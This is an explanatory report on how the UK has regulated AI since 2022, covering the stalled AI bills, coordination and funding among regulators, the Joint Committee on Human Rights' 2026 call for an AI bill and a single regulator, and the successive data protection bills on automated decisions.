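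Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records Holmes telling the Lords on 22 March 2024 that it was "time to legislate and to lead". The Lords completed its work on the bill on 10 May. In that day's debate, the minister, Viscount Camrose, thanked Holmes and described the government's progress with its own approach (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2024). The bill went to the Commons but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election later that month.

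Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025), the record for the 2024–26 session, shows that this time it got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate.

### After the change of government

Labour came to power in July 2024 with plans to legislate on the most powerful AI models. The legislation would not in itself have given regulators a duty to apply the principles, and the plans stalled. In 2025 a peer asked whether the consultation on an AI bill would come out in September. Patrick Vallance, whose review had warned against regulating too early and who was by then a minister in the Lords, replied that it would not be September and that he could not say more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025). That December, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall all but confirmed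 that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

The duty to have due regard has not become law either. After the election, the Ada Lovelace Institute again called for "new powers, resources and statutory underpinning for regulators". The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026, calling for a dedicated AI bill.

Ministers have relied on another round of letters instead. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, dated 28 January 2026, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked regulators to publish a plan by May. They suggested guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes suited to products that later change, and sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. They also asked for annual reports on how each regulator's approach had enabled "innovation and growth driven by AI".

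The letter presents public confidence in safety as a condition for wider use of AI, but it does not mention the five principles or a statutory duty. The annual reports, with their published metrics, resemble what the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2023. However, the institute wanted to measure whether regulators were applying the principles and reducing risks, while ministers were mainly interested in growth and barriers to using AI.

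The confusion about legal force also returned. On the web page that accompanies the letter, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), the government wrote that regulators "must also report on their progress every year", but the letter only asks them to. The page lists 19 recipients. Ten of the 13 regulators from 2024 were involved again, counting the Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority was on the list. The new ones included the Civil Aviation Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Environment Agency.

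The first replies arrived on time. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied for the Bank of England on 1 April in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*. The ICO (2026) followed on 29 May with a report on its progress under a strategy it had adopted the previous June and its plans for the next 12 months. As in 2024, ministers received an account of work already under way. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of the regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, found that some regulators outside the four-member Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had been slower to take account of AI than a minister, Baroness Lloyd, had envisaged.

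The new list omitted three of the regulators from 2024: Ofcom, the nuclear regulator and the EHRC. Ofcom still published a strategic approach to AI for 2026/27, which suggests that a large regulator with its own reasons to work on AI does not need a letter to do so. The EHRC's absence is harder to reconcile with the principles of 2022 and 2023, since both sets included fairness and the EHRC enforces discrimination law.

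## Whether separate regulators could coordinate and cope

DCMS admitted in July 2022 that its approach would need regulators to coordinate, have suitable legal powers and employ people who understood AI, but it had not yet worked out how to achieve any of this. By 2026 the larger regulators had hired specialists and were working together more, but ministers still had no complete list of the gaps between them, and the equality regulator's budget had barely changed in over a decade. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator.

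### Coordination, powers and skills

Coordination cannot give a regulator a legal power it lacks. If the supermarket's ranking program rejected far more women than equally qualified men, the obvious complaint would be sex discrimination, which is the EHRC's field. The EHRC could investigate the supermarket or help a rejected applicant to sue. But working with the ICO would not allow it to issue fines, as the ICO can for breaches of data protection law.

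DCMS wanted to spare companies from working through guidance from several regulators on the same principle, but it was less sure how to do this.

DCMS said that some regulators had invested quickly in AI expertise while others had no access to it. It suggested "pooled capabilities", meaning experts whom several regulators could share, and secondments from universities and industry. Secondments are a cheap way to bring in people who know the technology, but a regulator that borrows an engineer from a large AI developer will have to keep that engineer off work involving the developer's products.

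Regulators also need enough money to use their powers. The EHRC saw its shortage of money as a bigger obstacle than its powers, although DCMS had used it as its example of a regulator with weak powers. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that it had strong powers to gather evidence and could examine the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate. According to the uncorrected transcript, she said its difficulty with biased AI was "less about powers" than about capacity.

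### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

DCMS hoped the DRCF, which it called "ground-breaking", would provide most of the coordination. The ICO, Ofcom and the CMA founded the forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. Its members share what they know about new technologies, carry out joint research, advise businesses together and hold events for industry, campaigners and politicians.

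The forum can decide what its members study and what they publish together. It cannot write binding rules, fine a company or overrule one of its members. If the ICO and Ofcom disagreed about what a company should do, each would have to follow its own statute, and the company would have to wait for a compromise or a court ruling. A House of Lords committee had pointed out this weakness before DCMS published its paper. The IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector* reports that the peers called the forum "a small step" and were concerned that it had no robust way to resolve conflicts between regulators as its workload grew.

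So far the members seem to have managed without one. Ofcom requires some websites to find out which of their users are children, which usually means collecting personal data, while the ICO wants organisations to collect as little as they can. The two regulators could easily have given websites contradictory instructions, but they worked together on age checks, both in the forum and outside it. It helps that they share an office. In February 2026 they were also cooperating over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Ofcom was investigating X under online safety law, including whether it had properly considered people's privacy.

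But the forum leaves out regulators with an obvious interest in AI, including the EHRC and the MHRA. The supermarket's program raises questions of data protection and discrimination, so the regulators most concerned with it are the ICO and the EHRC, but only the ICO is a member. The forum's work with the EHRC on fairness in AI was a one-off project.

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the forum would admit more members if it found a gap, but that four was about right because a larger group is harder to coordinate. Coordination does get harder with size, since four regulators form six pairs that might have to agree on something, while the 13 regulators that published AI plans in 2024 form 78. Although a small forum can reach agreement, it does not cover all the uses of AI, and one large enough to do so would struggle to agree without somebody in charge.

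### The Turing Institute's study

On the day DCMS published its paper, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published the study *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. Its researchers interviewed people from regulators of different sizes and remits about what the regulators needed to oversee AI in their fields and to use it in their own work.

The researchers found that regulators were not yet ready for either task and would benefit from sharing knowledge, skills and tools. They recommended a common hub where regulators could work together on AI and draw on the same experts. A small regulator that needed a machine-learning specialist for three weeks a year could borrow one from the hub. The researchers wanted a politically independent centre of excellence in AI to host it, and their own institute fitted that description well.

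Interviews are a good way to learn what staff think they lack, but any public body has an interest in saying that it needs more resources. The study is therefore better evidence of which skills were missing than of how much harm the gaps were doing. The hub was still a sensible idea, because few regulators could justify a full team of AI specialists and all of them were competing with technology companies for the same people. It would have dealt with the skills shortage and helped with coordination, but it would not have given any regulator new powers.

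### Central functions and the missing gap analysis

In its 2023 white paper, the government chose to do much of this work itself. It planned central functions to monitor whether the framework was working, assess risks across the economy, help regulators interpret the principles consistently and watch for new developments. These functions would also support companies through test environments, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries. The government would run them at first and might later hand them to an independent body.

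By February 2024 DSIT had begun to build a central team and was planning a steering committee of officials and regulators. It had also agreed to analyse the gaps in regulators' powers and remits. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for this analysis in August 2023, and their chair, Greg Clark, was pleased that it would "now take place", according to Wired-Gov.

Two years later, the MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, whether the government had completed the analysis and what it had found. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the uncorrected transcript of a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 25 February, records his reply that he had not seen any single study of the gaps in AI regulation. His department had instead looked for gaps one harm at a time. He gave the example of chatbots that fell outside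 the Online Safety Act because they neither connected users with each other nor searched the live internet. Ministers were seeking powers to bring those chatbots under the Act.

The government moved quickly to close this gap, but Narayan could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own fields. When Onwurah asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government, he said each department was responsible for its own, with common guidance from the Government Digital Service. He did not know what powers the service had to enforce its standards.

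A government that relies on many regulators needs somebody to look at the whole system, because each regulator sees only its own part. DCMS recognised this in 2022, when it wrote of the need for "a clear overview" of how coherently the regulators were operating. Without one, ministers are more likely to hear about gaps that attract publicity, such as harm to children from chatbots, than about a faulty tool for managing warehouse shifts.

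### Money for regulators

The government's 2024 response to the consultation included £10 million for regulators' AI capabilities, mainly for research and practical tools. An equal split among the 13 regulators that published plans that spring would have given each about £770,000. If an AI specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the full £10 million would have paid for 20 specialists for five years. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom alone now has around 60 experts in AI and machine learning.

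The entire AI package for all regulators was also considerably smaller than one year's budget for the EHRC, a modest regulator. Stephenson told the same hearing that the government had set that budget at £17.1 million in 2012, as the minimum the EHRC needed to carry out its legal duties. It was still £17.1 million in February 2026, although she expected a small increase for the coming year. She put the real-terms loss at 35% over ten years, during which the EHRC had also taken on extra work, such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting.

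In its response to the 2023 white paper, the EHRC broadly supported the government's approach but warned that the system would fail if regulators did not receive enough funding, Computer Weekly reported. In early 2025 the government promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its next spending review. Stephenson said that nobody had discussed this with the EHRC.

By contrast, Ofcom told the committee that it had the resources to keep up with AI, and the ICO said that it could always do more with more money but chose its priorities within its budget. The government had also announced a new fund for regulators' AI capability, which it would run through the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit set up in 2024 to help new products through regulation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government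 had already planned to use that office to support regulators' work on sector guidance.

The differences between regulators' resources matter more than the average level. Ofcom can charge fees to the companies it regulates, while the EHRC depends on an annual government grant. A system that relies on existing regulators will therefore tend to be strongest where an industry pays for its own supervision, and weaker where none does, as with discrimination and many of the public services that use AI.

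### Joint advice and test environments

The government had more success in helping companies that deal with several regulators. In April 2024 the DRCF opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot with about £2 million of public money. A business could describe a new product that concerned at least two of the DRCF's four members and receive a single informal answer from all the regulators involved. The hub published anonymous summaries for other companies to learn from.

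This was useful to the sort of start-up that DCMS had imagined in 2022, but such a firm could not have got a joint answer on medical or legal advice, because the regulators in those fields do not belong to the forum. In February 2026 Breeze said that the members were looking at successors to the hub. William Malcolm of the ICO pointed to the forum's work on a Thematic Innovation Hub and its call for evidence on AI agents, which had gathered industry's views on the concerns of all four members.

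The ICO has also run its own sandbox for five years. Malcolm acknowledged a common complaint about such sandboxes, that companies want answers from every regulator involved, not just one. The ICO was using money from the Regulatory Innovation Office to study how it might allow more experiments.

The most ambitious plan is the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for the whole economy in which companies could test AI while the government relaxed some of the rules. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the government had consulted on the lab but had not finished designing it. He saw human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property as possible red lines that no test should cross. The committee asked whether tests would check for risks to human rights, and Narayan offered to write to it once the design was complete. The question is fair because a trial that respects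 people's rights may still lead to the approval of a product that harms them once thousands of organisations use it.

### The Joint Committee's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights looked at all these problems together in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Six of the committee's 12 members were from Labour, the governing party; the others were three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and a crossbench peer. The report contains 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

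The committee had begun its inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, lawyers, entrepreneurs, regulators and the minister. Google, Microsoft and Meta also gave evidence. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, advised the committee.

The witnesses were varied, but they were people and organisations with something to say about AI and human rights. The committee did not measure how often AI causes harm or compare that harm with the harm done by human decisions. Its evidence is strongest on the law, because the regulators who appeared before it could say exactly what their powers allowed.

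### Fragmentation and resources

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, so some people suffer harm that no regulator can put right. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of its report, adds that the existing laws are difficult to navigate and mostly apply only once an organisation uses AI. In the committee's view, regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of dangerous ones.

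The hearings support this. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product, and none could. Organisations must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said that it had "no veto as such". Narayan confirmed that compliance with most of the law is checked after release, and said that the AI Security Institute's tests of the most advanced models partly made up for this. Developers take part in those tests voluntarily.

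The committee's claim is too broad in one respect, because software that counts as a medical device has to meet legal requirements before a company may sell it, and the MHRA can take unsafe devices off the market. Chakrabarti asked why the country would not dream of doing without a medicines regulator but had no equivalent for AI. The answer may be that Britain already requires prior approval for some kinds of AI but not for others, such as the supermarket's ranking program.

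Stephenson said that healthcare has regulators with whom the EHRC can work on errors in public services, but social security does not. She described an attempt by HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, to find parents who continued to claim child benefit after leaving the country. According to Stephenson, 63% of the cases it identified involved people who had not left permanently. Some had returned across the Irish land border, for example, and others had never boarded their flight. It is not clear how far AI was responsible for these errors, but an AI system that relied on the same travel records would repeat them.

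The committee also examined regulators' resources and technical expertise. Its hearings suggest a gap between a large body like Ofcom, which has some 100 technology experts, and the EHRC, which has to cover equality law for the whole economy on a frozen budget. More money would help the EHRC whether or not Parliament creates a new regulator. Stephenson thought the government should first fund the existing regulators properly and pay for them to work together.

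### Redress

The committee concluded that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them, and those who find out may have no practical way to challenge it.

Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which she said was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. He could not easily find out how to complain other than by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. He had a right not to suffer discrimination, but the EHRC can pay for only a small number of such cases, and the same software checks many drivers.

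When Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked about redress, Narayan said people could sue for breach of contract or negligence, complain to the ICO about the use of their data, or bring a claim under employment law. They could also report harmful online content, which might lead Ofcom to examine a platform's systems. Narayan accepted that some of these routes work much better than others, and worried that AI might let wrongdoers act faster than regulators could respond.

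His list also shows why redress is hard to get. A person has to work out which law an AI system may have broken before choosing where to complain, and the organisation that used the system usually holds the information needed to do so. Campaigners and journalists can sometimes uncover a pattern that individuals cannot see. Lord Murray mentioned an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to identify possible benefit fraud. It turned out to produce discriminatory results, which he said came to light because of pressure from outside organisations.

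### Developers and deployers

The committee's criticism with the biggest implications for the law is that developers pass liability on to deployers. The committee thinks the law fails to target "those who actually create and shape the systems". Narayan's department had told the committee that organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory results. He added that developers also had to obey data protection law and other general laws, and that the government was making them criminally liable in one area, the ability of models to produce images of child sexual abuse.

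The committee proposed that every company in the supply chain have a duty of due diligence when it designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. The duty would depend on the company's role and how serious the risk was. In the supermarket's case, the developer of the language model might have to test it for bias and tell its customers the results. The software company would then have to check that its program ranks CVs fairly, and the supermarket would have to monitor whom the program rejects.

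This is better than leaving the supermarket to answer for all three, since it cannot inspect the model and probably has little power to negotiate with its developer. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every product that others will build on it. If its duty is too wide, the developer may forbid customers to use the model in recruitment, or charge them much more. A duty to test for common faults and disclose the results would avoid most of this problem, because the developer can do both without knowing who its customers will be.

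### An AI bill and a single regulator

The committee wanted the government to bring in a bill that would set broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice. According to Rijo and the committee's own summary, the main proposals were:

- Legal duties would increase with risk. Uses such as shopping or planning a party would have few requirements.
- Parliament would ban some uses outright after a public consultation. The candidates include subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and very powerful systems that could escape human control.
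- Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anybody could supply or use them.
- Organisations would have to say when they were using AI that significantly affects people, and explain what they were using it for.
- The bill would give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the UK has signed but not ratified.
- A single independent regulator would oversee AI, with a basis in statute.

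The regulator would monitor harms and risks, write codes of practice, set requirements for transparency and punish companies that broke the rules. It would also be the main point of contact for anyone with a concern about AI, so people like the Uber Eats driver would not have to find out where to complain. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted the regulator to have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

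These proposals resemble the EU's AI Act in several ways, and the committee thought the Act might be a useful starting point for the due diligence duties. The proposals would give the UK much of what DCMS set out to avoid in 2022, including central risk categories and a new institution. Requiring prior approval would also go further than most of the EU's rules, because the Act lets many developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

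### The government's position

The government had two months to reply. On 23 September, nine days after the report came out, Narayan (2026) wrote to another parliamentary committee that ministers were examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond to AI, and were considering every possible intervention. The letter did not accept or rule out a new regulator.

The deadline of 14 November passed without a response. Three days later a group of campaigners and academics, including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and the 5Rights Foundation, wrote to the prime minister. In the letter, published online as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they asked for a bill with binding duties throughout the life of an AI system, bans on uses incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator with enough power and money to do its job.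 They also wanted the government to ratify the Council of Europe convention and to allow no exemptions that would weaken people's protection.

The signatories feared that the government's silence reflected a habit of overlooking human rights. A three-day delay is weak evidence of that, but Labour's failure to introduce the bill it had promised in 2024 gave them better grounds for complaint. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also noted that the deadline had passed "with no commitments". In the copy of the letter that Open Rights Group posted on 1 December, the signatories still wrote that the government had not responded.

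Narayan had defended the reliance on specialist regulators at the February hearing, months before the committee reported. Like DCMS in 2022, he treated AI as a general-purpose technology, and he argued that the government regulates better when it can name a particular harm. He also pointed out that companies have the same existing legal duties whether they use AI or a simpler statistical method. This is a good reason not to write separate laws for every new technology, but it does not solve the problem the committee raised, that people struggle to enforce the laws they already have.

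### One regulator or many

Official opinion on this question has changed. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that the UK did "not need a new AI regulator" and that existing ones should adapt, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. That was before the public had access to chatbots and agents that work across many fields. The committee also asked for regulators to get better guidance and support, so its conclusion depended partly on help that some regulators still haven't received.

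A single regulator would have clear advantages where no specialist regulator exists, as in recruitment and social security. It could employ enough experts to examine a complicated model, and would spare several regulators from studying the same faults separately. It would also be clearly accountable if nobody had looked for gaps in regulation.

A new AI regulator would overlap with existing regulators, because AI is now part of almost everything they oversee. To judge a tumour classifier, it would need doctors as well as engineers, and it would duplicate the MHRA's work. It would also have to decide what counts as AI. A lender could escape its oversight by replacing a learned credit score with fixed rules that are just as unfair, whereas the FCA and the EHRC can deal with an unfair loan decision however the lender made it. Setting up a regulator takes years, and a new one might recruit the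 few specialists that existing regulators have managed to hire.

Breeze suggested a way to combine the two. If the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. The body could then settle questions that cross regulators' boundaries, such as whether a chatbot is a companion or a therapist. It would need powers that the DRCF lacks: to demand information from companies, decide which regulator leads on a case, and act itself where there is no regulator. It could also run the shared pool of experts that the Turing Institute proposed in 2022.

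The evidence supports adding a coordinating body more than it supports either a single regulator for all AI or the present arrangement. Specialist regulators that work well, such as the FCA and the MHRA, would keep their fields, and an applicant rejected by the supermarket's program would have somewhere to complain. The specialists would still need funding, because the EHRC may not be able to afford to take a discrimination case that the coordinating body refers to it.

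## The data protection bill introduced the same day

DCMS introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill on 18 July 2022. Unlike the six principles, the bill would have had legal force if Parliament had passed it, and the ICO could have acted against organisations that broke it. It covered personal data in general, not AI specifically, so it would have applied to the supermarket's ranking program but not to software that looks for scratches on machinery.

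Most of the Bill, which ran to 192 pages according to Inside Privacy's *A cautious approach*, had little to do with AI. In *Data Protection and Digital Information*, Warman (2022), the minister in charge, said the Bill included higher fines for nuisance calls, fewer cookie banners, digital identities and an electronic register of births and deaths. In its press release for the AI paper, the UK government still presented the Bill as a way to boost innovation in AI.

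The government had considered going further, asking in a 2021 consultation whether data protection law should deal with unfair AI more broadly. Respondents were divided, and some pointed out that AI can be unfair without using personal data. The UK government's response, *Data* (2022), left fairness to the planned AI white paper and kept to narrower changes in data law.

### The £1 billion in savings

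Warman told MPs that the changes could save businesses around £1 billion over ten years, but did not explain the figure. The government had already used the figure in June, in *New data laws to boost British business, protect consumers*.

The impact assessment, DCMS's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2022), covers the years 2022 to 2031. Its headline results do not include £1 billion. The closest match is the £82.3 million a year that DCMS expected businesses to save on compliance, which comes to £823 million over ten years before discounting. "Around £1 billion" looks like a generous rounding of that sum. DCMS broke the annual saving down as follows, in 2021 prices:

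| Change | Central estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Requests from people for their own data | £59.1 million |
| Cookies and electronic communications | £15.8 million |
| Use of data for listed "legitimate interests" | £3.5 million |
| Research | £2.6 million |
| AI and machine learning | £1.3 million |
| Total | £82.3 million |

AI accounted for less than 2% of the estimated savings. DCMS began with 360,000 businesses that used both AI and personal data, and took the 15% that found data protection guidance unclear. It estimated that these businesses spent £56 million a year on legal advice. It then assumed that a tenth of this spending was on advice about using personal data to make AI more accurate, and that the Bill would save a quarter of that amount. DCMS acknowledged that neither assumption was based on evidence. It also expected businesses to become more productive by using more data,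 but counted that benefit separately.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, had judged the first draft not fit for purpose, for reasons unrelated to AI. It passed the revised version, but in its *Data Reform Bill* (2022) it called the evidence for the assumptions about compliance savings "limited". It also questioned whether greater use of personal data would benefit society as a whole, since a company might use the data to work out how much each customer was willing to pay and set its prices accordingly, gaining at its customers' expense.

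Some data protection experts expected businesses to lose money. Decision Marketing's *Firms ‘face higher costs, not savings, under data laws’* reported their warnings of "costly changes" and a new patchwork of laws. DCMS had allowed for some of these costs, putting businesses' direct costs at £6.6 million a year and their direct benefits at £72.8 million, in 2019 prices. As with lighter AI rules, companies that sold to the EU would have gained less.

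When ministers introduced a second version of the Bill in March 2023, the UK government's *British Businesses to Save Billions Under New UK Version of GDPR* put the benefit to the economy at more than £4 billion over ten years. Tech Monitor compared an estimate of £4.7 billion with the earlier £1 billion. The government had mainly changed which figure it advertised, because DCMS had already put the Bill's total net benefit at £4.66 billion in 2022, most of it from digital identities. The UK government's *Overview of expected impact of changes made at Committee stage* attributes £2.2 billion of the new total, less than half, to businesses and £2.5 billion to the public sector.

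### Decisions made by software alone

Clause 11, on automated decision-making, was the most important part of the Bill for AI. The AI paper asked regulators to preserve people's ability to contest a decision, and clause 11 would have rewritten the law that gave people much of that ability.

In July 2022, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision that software had made alone. A decision was significant if it had a legal effect on someone or affected them to a similar degree. According to Woodhouse and Conway (2023) in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, an organisation could still leave such a decision to software if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorised it, or if the person had explicitly consented.

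Ministers had proposed to abolish Article 22. The consultation drew 2,924 responses, and the vast majority of those who answered this question opposed the proposal. Many considered the right to have a person review an automated decision a key safeguard. The government dropped the idea and decided instead to turn Article 22 into "a right to specific safeguards", with no general prohibition.

Clause 11 would therefore have let organisations leave significant decisions to software in most cases, even when none of the three exceptions applied. They would still have needed a lawful reason to use the data. After a decision, they would have had to tell the person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits would have remained for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

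The new wording was clearer about when a decision was "solely" automated, which respondents had found hard to determine. Woodhouse and Conway, who describe the second version of the Bill, explain that a decision would qualify if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". A bank could not easily avoid the safeguards by having an employee click "approve" on every result.

### Research and model development

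Data protection law gives scientific researchers more freedom than most other users of personal data. The government wanted to define scientific research in the law itself, using language from the explanatory text that accompanies the UK GDPR. The definition covered any research that could "reasonably be described as scientific", including privately funded commercial research. A company training a model to find tumours on patients' scans would have had a good claim to be doing research, though it is less obvious that a company training a general chatbot would have.

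The Bill would also have made it easier for researchers to collect data before they knew exactly how they would use it. People could have consented to an area of research if its purpose could not yet be fully specified. Hordern (2022), in *The outlook for scientific research*, read the Bill as removing the need to define the ultimate research purpose in advance. Researchers who had collected data directly from people and wanted to reuse it for a new study would not have had to inform them all again if this took disproportionate effort. The government had in mind long-term studies of conditions such as degenerative neurological disease, where it can be almost impossible to contact every participant again.

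The government had also asked whether organisations should be freer to use personal data to train and test AI. Most respondents saw no need, saying existing law already allowed experiments. This somewhat weakens the claim that data law was holding AI back.

Labour, then in opposition, worried that companies would describe ordinary commercial work as science. In May 2023 its spokesperson Stephanie Peacock proposed excluding children's data from commercial research under the new definition, and requiring the ICO to publish a statutory code on what counted as scientific. The minister, John Whittingdale, replied that the exclusion could obstruct companies' research into children's diseases, and that the ICO could update ordinary guidance more easily than a code. The committee rejected both amendments by nine votes to six. Whittingdale's concern about medical research was reasonable, but a narrower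 exclusion could have allowed for it, and guidance does not bind companies that prefer a broader reading.

### Paperwork and the regulator

Under existing law, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. A bank with new credit-scoring software would have to describe what the software does, identify the risks to applicants and say how it would reduce them. Many organisations must also keep records of how they use data and appoint a data protection officer.

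The Bill would have relaxed these duties. Clifford Chance's *The UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2022) lists changes to record-keeping and to the assessment of high-risk uses, and a "senior responsible individual" in connection with the data protection officer's role. Warman described the aim as "focusing on outcomes not box-ticking". DCMS's table of compliance savings does not list any of these changes separately. The Open Data Institute's *ODI briefing Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Lords committee stage* objected to the weaker requirements for impact assessments. These assessments matter particularly for AI, because a bank's written account of how it tested its software may be the best evidence a regulator has if it later suspects bias.

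The Bill would also have transferred the ICO's functions to a new body, the Information Commission. Its objectives would put more emphasis on economic growth and innovation, and Parliament and the public could judge it by published performance indicators. It would have stronger investigative powers. People would normally complain to the organisation concerned before going to the regulator, which DCMS expected to save the work of 16 to 20 full-time staff in the long term.

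Open Rights Group's *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* warned that wider ministerial powers would let the government "co-opt the Information Commissioner". Warman insisted that the regulator would remain "operationally independent". An objective to promote growth could make the regulator more reluctant to restrict a profitable use of AI, although it does not in itself threaten the regulator's independence.

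### Objections and replies

Critics objected most to clause 11. Big Brother Watch's *Response to data law “reform” plans* (2022) accused the government of wanting to rip up hard-won rights. Public Law Project's *Individuals at risk following new data bill* accepted that automated decisions can be quicker and more consistent, but warned of discrimination and asked Parliament to delete the clause and keep Article 22. The dispute was over whether an organisation should have to justify leaving a decision to software, as the old rule required, or could go ahead and leave it to the person affected to object, as clause 11 proposed.

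The government thought the safeguards were enough. When MPs asked for more transparency, a minister replied that organisations would already have to inform people "as soon as is practicable" after a decision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023). Being informed helps only people who then use their rights. Employers have told the ICO that rejected job applicants rarely use theirs, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in 2026 that people often do not know an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them.

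Peacock pointed out a gap that also existed in the old law. Data protection law mainly protects people whose own data an organisation uses, but a company can train a model on one group's data and use it to make decisions about another group. For example, a lender might stop offering loans in a neighbourhood because its model predicted too many defaults there. Residents would lose out even if the lender held no data on them. Peacock wanted to give such "decision subjects" the same rights as everyone else. Tennison (2022) had also called for people affected by automated decisions to have more power, in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The committee accepted none of Labour's amendments to this part of the Bill.

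People also disagreed about changes to the right to see the data an organisation holds on them, which they may need to challenge a decision. An organisation could refuse a request, or charge for it, if it was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive". The Trades Union Congress, the Public Law Project and the consumer group Which? feared that organisations would apply the new label to any request they did not want to answer. Whittingdale considered the new wording clearer. Ministers had justified the change partly by saying it would bring these requests into line with freedom of information law. A commentator in the Law Gazette called this comparison "false and meaningless", because anyone can make a freedom of information request but people ask for their own data.

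Opposition parties also feared for the UK's "adequacy" status, the EU's formal finding that British law protects data well enough for it to flow freely from Europe. The government replied that the EU does not require other countries to have identical rules. That is correct, but DCMS accepted that the risk of losing the status would grow as British law diverged. It estimated that losing it would cost businesses a one-off £190 million to £460 million, plus £210 million to £410 million a year in lost exports. Even the lower annual figure is more than twice the £82.3 million that businesses were expected to save each year. DCMS left these costs out of the Bill's net benefit because it could not say how likely the UK was to lose the status.

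### Three bills

MPs were due to debate the 2022 Bill's general principles on 5 September 2022, but Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership that day and the government postponed the debate to reconsider the Bill. The debate never took place, and on 8 March 2023 ministers withdrew the Bill and introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, much of which was the same.

MPs debated the second Bill on 17 April 2023 and passed it on 29 November. It reached the House of Lords on 6 December and was still in committee there when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, so it fell.

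Labour had criticised the Bill in opposition for weakening protection against automated decisions, but revived much of the Bill in government. It introduced the new Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024). The new Bill became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* when it received royal assent on 19 June 2025.

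The Act contains the relaxed rule on automated decisions, the research provisions and the new regulator. It leaves out the changes to data protection officers, records and impact assessments, and the "vexatious" test for people's requests. DCMS had expected 72% of the compliance savings it predicted in 2022 to come from those requests, so its estimate can't be used to predict what the Act will save. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* attributes the failure of a more sweeping overhaul to concern about keeping adequacy. If so, the EU had more influence over the final law than the 2022 talk of Brexit freedoms suggested.

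Campaigners repeated their objections to the new Bill. The Public Law Project argued in evidence to MPs that clause 80, the successor to clause 11, would remove the existing right for every decision that did not use sensitive data. Open Rights Group wanted Parliament to consider extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions. This would have helped a borrower whose loan officer nearly always followed the computer's score, but it would also have covered a great many routine decisions in which software played only a small part. Parliament would therefore have needed to say how much influence software must have on a decision for Article 22 to apply.

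### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a £5,000 loan through a bank's app. Software scores her application and refuses it within seconds, and no employee looks at it. The table compares her position under the three sets of rules.

| Question | Law of July 2022 | The 2022 Bill | Law of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could software alone refuse the loan? | Only under one of three exceptions | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards |
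| Could she ask for a person to intervene? | Yes, if the bank relied on the contract or her consent | Yes | Yes |
| Could she contest the refusal? | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |
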